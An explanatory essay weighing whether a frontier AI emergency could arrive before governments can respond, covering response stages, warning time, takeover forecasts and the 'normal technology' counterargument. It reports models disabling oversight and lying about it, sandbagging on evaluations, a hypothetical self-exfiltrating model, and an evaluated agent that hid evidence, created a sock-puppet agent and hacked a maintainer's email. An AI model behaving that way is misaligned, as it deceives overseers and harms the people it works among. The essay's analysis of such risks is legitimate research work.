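# Could a frontier AI emergency arrive before institutions can respond?

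## What an AI emergency is and what responding to one requires

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions and planning a marketing campaign. A few companies build these models with very large sums of private money, and the models have improved fast. Some researchers and officials fear that this combination will produce a serious accident or attack before governments can deal with one. Others think that the danger is further off, or that institutions will cope as they have with earlier technologies, and that hurried rules do damage of their own. Much of this dispute is about timing, and it is hard to follow without knowing what kind of event the two sides have in mind and what responding to it would require.

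### What counts as an emergency

An AI emergency is an event that an AI system causes or enables, that threatens severe harm, and that needs a response within hours, days or weeks. The time limit excludes slower problems, such as job losses from automation, which may be just as serious but leave time for ordinary political processes.

Definitions of an AI emergency differ. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, uses "AI crisis" for any threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier system. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US federal government, includes only "time-sensitive" threats. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI catastrophe by its scale, as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of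 damage. An emergency can begin long before the damage reaches that level, since the purpose of responding is to prevent it.

Three kinds of emergency come up again and again:

- **Loss of control**, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and control is hard to regain. For example, an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's servers to rented cloud computers and goes on running there.
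- **Deliberate misuse.** For example, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the coding agent of the US company Anthropic, to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries, until Anthropic disrupted the campaign.
- **Cascading failure** of systems that depend on AI. For example, banks, hospitals and power companies all rely on one model, and a single fault in it halts or corrupts their work on the same day.

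Real cases may mix these. If a foreign government steals a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), the developer has lost control of the model to other people, and what follows is misuse.

Loss of control is the hardest kind of AI emergency to define. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing such incidents, adopts a narrower definition from an international scientific report, under which the system must already be operating outside anyone's control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if there is enough disruption. Under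 RAND's definition, an emergency can begin while an engineer could still switch the model off, whereas an official using the narrower one may wait until that is no longer possible.

### Who would respond

The developer is usually the first to respond, because it holds the logs of what its models do. Cloud companies also have a role, because they own the computers on which models run. Regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office oversee the developers, and national safety institutes study and test their models. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the Korean institute's mandate includes loss of control, while its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

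Legislatures give these bodies their powers and can take months or years to do so. Emergency services, from hospitals and police to cyber-response teams, deal with the consequences whether or not they know an AI system caused them. An international network connects the safety institutes, but it works on measurement and evaluation. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident.

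### The stages of a response

Response time is the time an institution needs to notice a danger, attribute it, decide what to do, gain the legal authority to do it, and act. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) use an escaped model as a test case. They ask who would detect the escape if it happened today, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model.

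**Noticing** an AI emergency is hard because the people who can see the cause often cannot see the harm. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this detection asymmetry in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. A developer may learn that someone has copied its model's weights but not what the thief does with them, while the eventual victims know nothing of the theft. Reporting rules can make this problem worse. As Gomez and colleagues read SB 53, California's law on frontier models, the theft of weights becomes reportable only after death, injury or property damage. The European Union's AI Act also requires reporting only after harm in most cases. SB 53 does make an exception for a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, which might cover the escaped model. By contrast, governments must notify the World Health Organization of a single case of smallpox,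 because waiting for many cases would miss the best moment to act.

**Attributing** means finding out which system is behind an event and who is running it. Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation criteria on ten incidents. In one, an AI coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. Neither the agent's operator nor the underlying model could be identified, so there was nobody to order to shut it down. Responders don't need to complete attribution before they act, though. Health authorities respond to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate, and Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria partly because responders can rarely establish it in the first hours.

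**Deciding** can fail even when the facts are known. In another of the ten incidents, OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations between ChatGPT and a user who later carried out a school shooting. The chatbot did not cause the attack, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities, even though it had a warning and knew its source. The difficulty is more general for loss of control. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials would have to debate whether an incident was an emergency while it was under way. Who decides also matters. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a study of how crises change governance, finds that decisions can come quickly where everyone accepts the decision-maker's authority, and that responses fragment or stall where they do not.

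**Gaining legal authority** is a separate step because an agency can know what to do without having the right to do it. Stopping the escaped model might require the power to get a cloud company's records and then order a shutdown. Chatham House observes that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and emergency procedures but rarely create new ones.

**Acting**, the last stage, depends on physical and technical facts that no decision can change. Mengesha and colleagues note that cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work at all if a system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Late detection can therefore make this stage take longer or fail.

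### Warning time

Warning time is the time between the first recognised sign of a danger and the harm itself. If *W* is the warning time, and each *t* is the time that one stage takes when the stages follow one another, an institution prevents the harm only if

$$t_{notice} + t_{attribute} + t_{decide} + t_{authority} + t_{act} < W$$

The person who first recognises the sign may not work for the institution that has to respond. A regulator's time to notice therefore includes the wait for the developer's report. Zhang and colleagues list several reporting deadlines: 24 hours in California where there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, 72 hours for safety incidents under New York's RAISE Act, and two to five days for the most serious cases in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Suppose a company subject to a 72-hour rule discovers an escape on Monday morning, four days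 before the harm will come on Friday morning. If the company reports at the deadline, the regulator hears on Thursday morning and has one day for everything else. Even if the regulator could do the rest in two days, which would be very quick for a public body, it would finish a day late although the company had followed the rule.

Because the total response time is a sum, speed at four stages cannot make up for failure at the fifth. If an agency never obtains the power to order a shutdown, the response is never completed, even if the agency noticed the danger within minutes. Mengesha and colleagues found the same problem when they rated 13 government capabilities against a set of invented crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government lacking any one of them would fail. Far fewer capabilities were irreplaceable in the biological scenarios. These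 numbers are illustrative at best, because the research team did the rating itself, no capability had more than two ratings, and 52 others on its list had none.

Warning time depends on the kind of emergency and on who is watching for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) on loss of control says that such an event would probably develop gradually and then suddenly, rather than overnight. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore proposes indicators to watch, including scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to follow its developer's. But a gradual build-up lengthens the warning time only if someone recognises the early signs. Misuse may produce few signs to recognise, because a competent attacker hides them.

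### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

People worried that institutions move too slowly before frontier AI existed. The pacing problem is the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on this problem. Andrew Askland's introduction uses privacy law as an example. Legislators write rules for an information technology as it exists at the time, but the technology changes and the wording no longer fits what companies do. Askland explains that law applies principles to facts, so judges, legislators and regulators whose facts are wrong or out of date cannot apply even good principles well.

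David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but they need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law in an afternoon would have solved the pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma, because while a ban was still easy to impose, it would not know what to ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, says policymakers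 face a similar "evidence dilemma" over general-purpose AI, in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Collingridge offered several remedies for the dilemma, which Genus and Stirling list in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They include keeping several technical options open and managing how deeply any one of them becomes entrenched. History is also more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards, so regulation worked even though it came late. The worst accidents in nuclear power, Collingridge's own leading example, were hard to analyse in advance. Nuclear power still turned out safer than many expected, partly because the risk was concentrated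 in a small number of facilities where engineers could build in several layers of protection.

The article includes "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest cases, which fairly describes general-purpose AI. But frontier models come from a few developers using large data centres, which makes them more like nuclear power in that respect, at least until someone copies the weights.

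### Two questions about time

In the same article, regulation that catches up late counts as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly before then. Each year of delay in regulating car exhaust did harm, but the rules still worked when they came, whereas a rule that arrives the week after an emergency is too late to help with it.

Whether lasting rules arrive in time is a separate question from whether anyone can handle an acute event in time. People often merge the two, but the answers can differ. A country with no AI statute might contain an AI-assisted cyberattack within hours, using its existing security agency and general powers. Mengesha and colleagues provisionally judged that existing institutions could provide several of the capabilities needed for biological and cyber crises without special preparation. They were less hopeful about loss-of-control crises.

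Modern AI laws may be of little use in an emergency. A duty to report incidents assumes that the office receiving the report can trace the cause and contain the damage, but Mengesha and colleagues find that current laws leave tracing and containment unspecified. The British government's risk register classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure on society, rather than an acute one that might need an immediate response.

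Slow lawmaking weakens an emergency response at particular stages, because lasting rules determine how soon a regulator hears of a danger and what it may lawfully order. It has much less effect on whether engineers can trace a runaway model or whether a data centre's staff will answer the phone. If a parliament needs three years to pass an AI law, that is strong evidence about the country's ability to make lasting rules, but only indirect evidence about what it could do in three days.

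## The case that an emergency will come first

Few people set out the whole argument that an AI emergency will arrive before institutions can respond. Different authors supply different parts of it, and some who supply a part would not accept the conclusion. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Investment keeps adding computing power and skilled people to frontier AI development.
2. Capabilities grow exponentially, and AI's part in its own development may make them grow faster still.
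3. Dangerous abilities arrive as by-products of general progress, often before anyone has tested for them.
4. Institutions work in years.
5. The same investment creates interests that resist restraint.

The conclusion is that an emergency will probably come before institutions are ready for it.

### What supports the premises

Capital spending by five large American technology companies is projected to rise from about $150 billion in 2023 to $770 billion in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Such spending pays for larger training runs. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimated that the computing power used in the largest runs had grown about fivefold a year. If that continued until 2030, the largest runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much. They thought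 this growth was technically feasible, but warned that companies might cut back sharply if revenue was disappointing.

Training algorithms are becoming more efficient while the computing power used for training grows. In *The closing window for AI governance*, four researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, multiply a four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute by a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. They call the result, 12 to 15 times a year, an "effective capability gain". The label is misleading because the figure measures how much more training a developer can in effect do each year, and 12 times the training doesn't make a model 12 times as good at any particular task.

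Direct measures of ability have also risen fast. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. Progress has also been faster than some forecasts. Bengio and colleagues cite experts who gave even odds that models would score 75% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by 2030. The panel reports a top score of 88% in 2026.

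The claim that AI will speed up its own development is more speculative, and those who make it usually say "may". The panel notes that AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code, and that some forecasters expect this to accelerate progress. CFG describes years of expected progress happening in months. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that, at some point in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Most of them did not expect this acceleration, but even 8% is a high probability for something that would upset every government's planning.

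Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone intending them. A system that writes working code can also help to write malware, and one that summarises research can help someone plan an attack. Some abilities also appear suddenly. Models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, with no gradual improvement beforehand. Researchers disagree about how common such jumps are and whether better methods could predict them.

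The United Nations panel's main example of a dangerous ability is how well Anthropic's Mythos and similar models can hack. Within weeks of testing, such models found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Defenders need the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a developer can hardly build a model that helps them without also making it useful to attackers. But the example is weak support for the claim that dangers arrive before anyone tests for them, because researchers had followed the growth of these skills for several years and developers restricted access to the models instead of releasing them to the public.

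The weaknesses of the tests themselves support that claim better. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

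The best-known premise is that institutions are slow. Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give the example of rules that impose duties on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer, so a model below the threshold may now be more capable than the drafters had in mind. Even a yearly report could not keep up with the field, so Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published an update to the 2025 edition of theirs, as they explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

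The EU's AI Act is another example of Collingridge's dilemma. CFG points out that the Act took more than three years to pass and will be hard to amend. But in the same paper, CFG calls the EU's efforts possibly premature, since they may commit institutions to a path that does not fit how AI develops.

The CFG researchers observe that big technology companies have resisted restraint by winning concessions from governments and threatening to withdraw services from whole regions. This evidence is about technology companies in general, and CFG only predicts that AI companies might use the tactic more. Bengio and colleagues describe a subtler pressure that requires no lobbying: a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a government that sees AI as a strategic asset may hesitate to slow its own companies while other countries press on.

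### Which premises the conclusion needs

The argument concludes that an emergency will arrive before institutions are ready to deal with it. Premise 4, that institutions are slow, is essential because it is the reason to expect them to be ready late. Expecting the emergency early requires part of premise 2, that progress will continue in some form, and part of premise 3, that progress tends to bring danger.

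The other points strengthen the argument but aren't essential to it. Progress should continue because of investment, though better methods might sustain it even if spending stopped growing. Corporate resistance would keep institutions from simply speeding up, but legislatures are slow even when nobody lobbies them. The emergency would come sooner if AI accelerated its own development, but ordinary growth might also bring it before institutions can respond.

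Exponential growth is not strictly necessary either. Slow, steady progress would do if models were already close to a dangerous level. What exponential growth adds is a limit on how much comfort anyone can take from distance. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, and that models become dangerous at *k* times today's level. They reach that level after

$$t = d \log_2 k$$

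months. If the dangerous level is 64 times today's, models are six doublings away from it, which takes 24 months at one doubling every four months and 42 months at one every seven. If the level is really 1,024 times today's, they need ten doublings, or 40 to 70 months. An official who underestimated the dangerous level by a factor of 16 would therefore gain only 16 to 28 extra months on discovering the mistake.

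This calculation assumes that the doubling will continue, but it may not. Bengio and colleagues treat four scenarios for 2030 as plausible, ranging from a stall to an acceleration. The scenarios come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. The historical parallel for a stall is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The figures for 2026 show no sign of a stall so far.

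A worse problem is that the calculation also assumes some value of *k* is dangerous, and no benchmark shows what that value is. A model that can finish a month-long software project on its own may change the labour market, but that ability is not in itself an emergency. Even someone who accepts every growth figure can reasonably ask why the growth should lead to disaster.

### The missing premise

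More capable AI would lead to an emergency only if other conditions also held. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Growth curves bear mainly on the first condition, which is itself demanding. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and keep running despite attempts to shut it down, combining these abilities over an extended period in the real world. Bengio and colleagues judged that no system could yet do this, but their evidence stops before December 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

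The evidence on propensity used to come mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In *'Sock puppets'*, the journalist Field (2026) relays the researcher Paul Christiano's account of a more recent case that went beyond simulation, during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude had posted malicious code on GitHub, a public site for sharing software, to complete a challenge. When the project's maintainers stood in its way, the agent hid evidence, created a second agent that posed as a user of the software to support its request, and hacked a maintainer's email. This is only one case, and people had set the agent its task, but it shows a system deceiving real people in pursuit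 of a goal, which is a large part of what "propensity" means here.

Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has little opportunity, whereas an agent with access to cloud computing might create new machines or copy its own weights. Commercial interests matter here as well as in the fifth premise, which concerns resistance to rules. Competition may lead companies to give agents wider permissions and spend less on safeguards, and so help cause the emergency that the rules were supposed to prevent.

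In deliberate misuse, a person supplies the harmful intent, so the AI system itself need not misbehave. Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but defenders have the same tools. The United Nations panel reports that the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after they brought in advanced models. More capable models lead to a cyber emergency only if they help attackers more than defenders, or help them sooner. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether they will.

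A complete version of the argument would therefore include a sixth premise:

6. At a level of capability that models will soon reach, some AI system or its user will have the means, the inclination and the opportunity to do severe harm, and defences will not have kept up.

This premise is the hardest to support from trends, and people who agree about the other five disagree widely about it. Some experts think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others consider human extinction plausible.

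### The moderate version: rules will lag

The best-supported version of the argument leaves out the sixth premise and concludes only that rules will fall behind the technology, increasing the risk of serious harm. Large expert bodies hold this view, though cautiously.

Bengio and colleagues describe a mismatch between AI progress, which happens over months, and lawmaking, which takes years, but they recommend no policy. Because of the evidence dilemma, they warn against acting too early as well as too late. They also say that managing a possible loss of control could require substantial preparation in advance, even though its likelihood and timing remain unclear. This is a reason to prepare even if an emergency isn't probable.

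The United Nations panel uses stronger language, warning that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also finds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology. But the panel calls the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", thinks that most of the instruments governments need already exist, and says there is still time to coordinate global oversight. UN India's *AI explained* adds that this time may be short.

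Statements around the report's launch were more urgent than the report. UN News (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told governments "do not wait". In a United Nations (2026) press release, Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves. That does not establish how likely such harm is, because science also cannot guarantee the safety of many things that are unlikely to kill anyone. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the agreement between the two documents is less independent than their long lists of contributors suggest.

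CFG stresses urgency more than the other two, and its paper ends by calling for immediate action because the window is "rapidly narrowing". The paper grew out of ten scenarios, which are useful for exploring what could happen but poor for estimating how likely it is. CFG thinks the mismatch exists whatever capabilities one assumes, because existing systems can already transform labour markets and democratic institutions once enough people use them. Its argument would therefore still apply if AI progress slowed, but it is less relevant to emergencies because these changes are slow.

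The moderate version can be true without any emergency occurring, and even in a country that handles emergencies well.

### The strong version: a takeover within a few years

Paul Christiano makes a much stronger claim. He helped invent the technique that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including a US president, would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process.

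He put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development and so lower the risk, but he thinks it would remain exceptionally high even then. A few days later, in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Patel (2026), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that slow them down much. He also saw about a one-in-three chance that the current path leads within a year to superintelligence, by which he means AI much better than humans at almost everything.

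These figures are compatible only if the annual risk grows or precautions reduce it substantially. A constant 10% a year adds up to about 27% over three years, well below even odds. Christiano does expect much of the risk to come after the first year, and the estimate of even odds assumes development at full speed.

His argument depends much less on legislatures being slow than the moderate version does. He expects AI systems to improve one another rapidly, and thinks it quite likely that developers would lose control of them along the way. Slowing down midway would be risky, because security at the leading companies is too weak to stop someone from stealing the models or the methods and carrying on. He also doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice that things are going wrong and respond. A takeover as he defines it could not be contained afterwards,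 so institutions would have to complete every stage of their response before it happened.

Christiano is well placed to judge and has unusual access to what developers think, but his numbers are personal judgements. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he speaks as a private citizen and not for the board. The developments he cites include hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems within about a month, and a finding about Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. These are good reasons to expect powerful AI sooner than most people did a year ago, but they are much weaker evidence about whether such AI would take over.

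Others have also come to expect major changes sooner. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer the lectures are named after, said at the event that superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to ensure it stays under control, as Field reports. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) writes that he now thinks enormous changes may come within months. He also notes that Christiano stresses how uncertain the timing is.

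The sixth premise is implicit in Christiano's numbers. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year and accounts for nearly all of a one-year takeover risk above 10%, then he must think it would lead to a takeover in the same year more than 30% of the time. One reason may be that, according to Patel's summary, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Someone who accepted his timing but thought developers would keep control nine times out of ten would put the risk at about 3%.

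## The case that there is more time, and that haste has costs

There are two separate arguments against the claim that an emergency will arrive before institutions can respond. The first is that AI will change the world over decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. The second is that hurried rules do harm, however much time there is. Someone can accept either without the other. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the first but still argues that the United States and its allies must not slow down while their adversaries continue.

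### Methods, applications and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and because they expect it to affect society only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

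Their main distinction is between methods, applications and adoption, each with its own limit on how fast it can proceed. A method, such as the large language model, extends what AI can do in general. An application turns the method into a product, such as a code editor that writes part of the program. Adoption happens when people use the product and reorganise their work around it.

The cost of computing limits how fast AI methods can improve, and so does researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas, which kept neural networks on the margins for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on these limits and think their argument would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

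Applications take longer because developers have to learn from real use, where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved in a similar way, as better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra attributes the delay both to waiting for data and to people who may not want to be guinea pigs while the system still has bugs.

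Adoption can take longer still. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Software users also need time to change their habits, even though free software can reach a billion devices in a day.

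Narayanan and Kapoor worry less than others about the pace of research because research is only one of the steps before a technology affects the economy. Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, three more to become a reliable product, and another ten to spread through the economy. If AI halves the first step, the effects arrive after 14 years instead of 15. They accordingly say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. The growth figures behind the emergency argument therefore do little to refute that thesis.

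But the example covers only effects that need all three steps. If an attacker can use a new method within a month of its development, without reorganising a factory, halving the development time would cut the total wait from 25 months to 13. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow process of adoption. They instead base their argument about misuse on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers, and on how well society can absorb successful attacks.

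They have no equally clear answer for a system that does harm inside the company developing it. The 2025 guide locates AI's risks in deployment rather than development. A company that lets AI agents work on its own code and servers has, in a sense, deployed them, but it has skipped nearly everything that makes deployment slow, such as persuading customers and satisfying a sector regulator. The agent that hacked a software maintainer's email during a British government evaluation didn't need to be adopted across the economy to do so either.

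### What the adoption figures show

The best-known figure comes from an August 2024 survey, which found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison equates using a chatbot once a month with using a computer all day, and that a PC cost far more. They say generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

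They also point out in the guide that hardly anyone was using "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, nearly a year after their first release. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. The delay supports their claim that people are slow to change their habits, but the later rise shows that a developer can sometimes remove this obstacle quickly by changing the product.

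Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, reviewed research up to November 2025 and found the early results on AI agents in office work inconclusive. Some surveys tentatively suggested higher productivity, while others found a negligible effect, which some attributed to companies' disorganized data. The wider economy looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the writer Derek Thompson, who noted that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

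These figures are good evidence that AI has not caused sudden mass unemployment so far. They are weaker evidence about emergencies, partly because the survey is more than two years old and reveals little about today's agents. Slow adoption also doesn't imply weak models, and Negele and colleagues warn against inferring capabilities from adoption rates.

A national average of AI use doesn't show how much AI is used at the companies where loss of control would probably start. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan said that AI researchers and software engineers were having to adapt first. AI could spread slowly through hospitals and law firms and still do much of the work at the companies that build it.

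### Why people might stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence", as usually described, an incoherent idea. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. On their account, greater capability leads to loss of control in two steps. A capable system acquires power, then uses it against people's interests. Much safety research tries to prevent the second step through alignment, which means giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on the first step and keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

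Engineers already have many ways to control AI systems. They can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, monitor it while it runs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. These methods don't require a person to approve every action, which would eliminate most of the benefit of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.

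They also expect companies to want this control, because unreliable AI makes a poor product. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a strong reputation for safety and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But neither the market nor regulators did much about the social harms of recommendation algorithms, because people could rarely trace a harm to an algorithm the way they could easily connect a crash with a car. Since attribution is also hard in an AI emergency, social media may be the closer parallel.

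Narayanan and Kapoor think a dangerously literal-minded system would fail long before anyone gave it important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down and redesign it. A system that behaves well until it has enough power is harder to catch. They call deception a "mere engineering problem" and note that defenders can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to help. They may be right, but engineering problems take time to solve, and this one is getting harder as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough.

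Control measures also work only if companies use them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe letting AI complete larger tasks from start to finish as an "ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting risks to discourage companies from going too far. That is plausible where failures are small and frequent, but a company would learn little in time from a rare, very large failure.

They have become less confident on one point. In 2025 the guide said that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits on its power lie outside the system. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling the framework correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take self-improvement seriously and want early warning of it, although expert reviewers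 rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace for society.

This makes self-improvement a bigger point of disagreement than it was in 2025. Someone who thinks self-improvement is close can accept most of the framework but deny that it will apply for much longer. The guide adds that if its view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A government therefore can't treat "decades" as an estimate that might be off by a year or two.

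### Resilience instead of forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor begin the essay's policy argument by questioning risk estimates such as Christiano's. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from many past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. They argue that there is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such estimates.

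Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects to setting such risks apart and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example seems to support this objection, since a 2% chance was a good reason to keep watching closely. Narayanan and Kapoor do want more research on AI risks, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do before the results are in.

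They propose resilience, the capacity to take a shock and keep working. It requires less foresight than prevention, because stronger hospitals and better-defended networks are useful whatever causes the next crisis. Most of their measures, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and technical expertise in government, would help whether or not superintelligence is coming. But they also favour competition and the open release of models, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. A government that adopts those policies is therefore still relying on a forecast about whether superintelligence is coming.

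Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They doubt that nonproliferation can last, since the techniques are widely known and training keeps getting cheaper. They estimate in the 2026 essay that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If governments rely on that gap and it closes, they may have no other defence.

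A few months can still help someone who has to repair a power grid's software. The same essay accepts that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and Kapoor and colleagues later wrote that slowing change "can buy valuable time". They are much less opposed to modest delays than the title "normal technology" might suggest.

A more serious difficulty is that resilience also needs governments to act. Legislatures have to provide money, agencies have to work together, and somebody has to build warning systems and help the schools and hospitals that can't defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has so far done little of this and isn't known for being good at it. Their remedy therefore depends on the same slow institutions as everyone else's.

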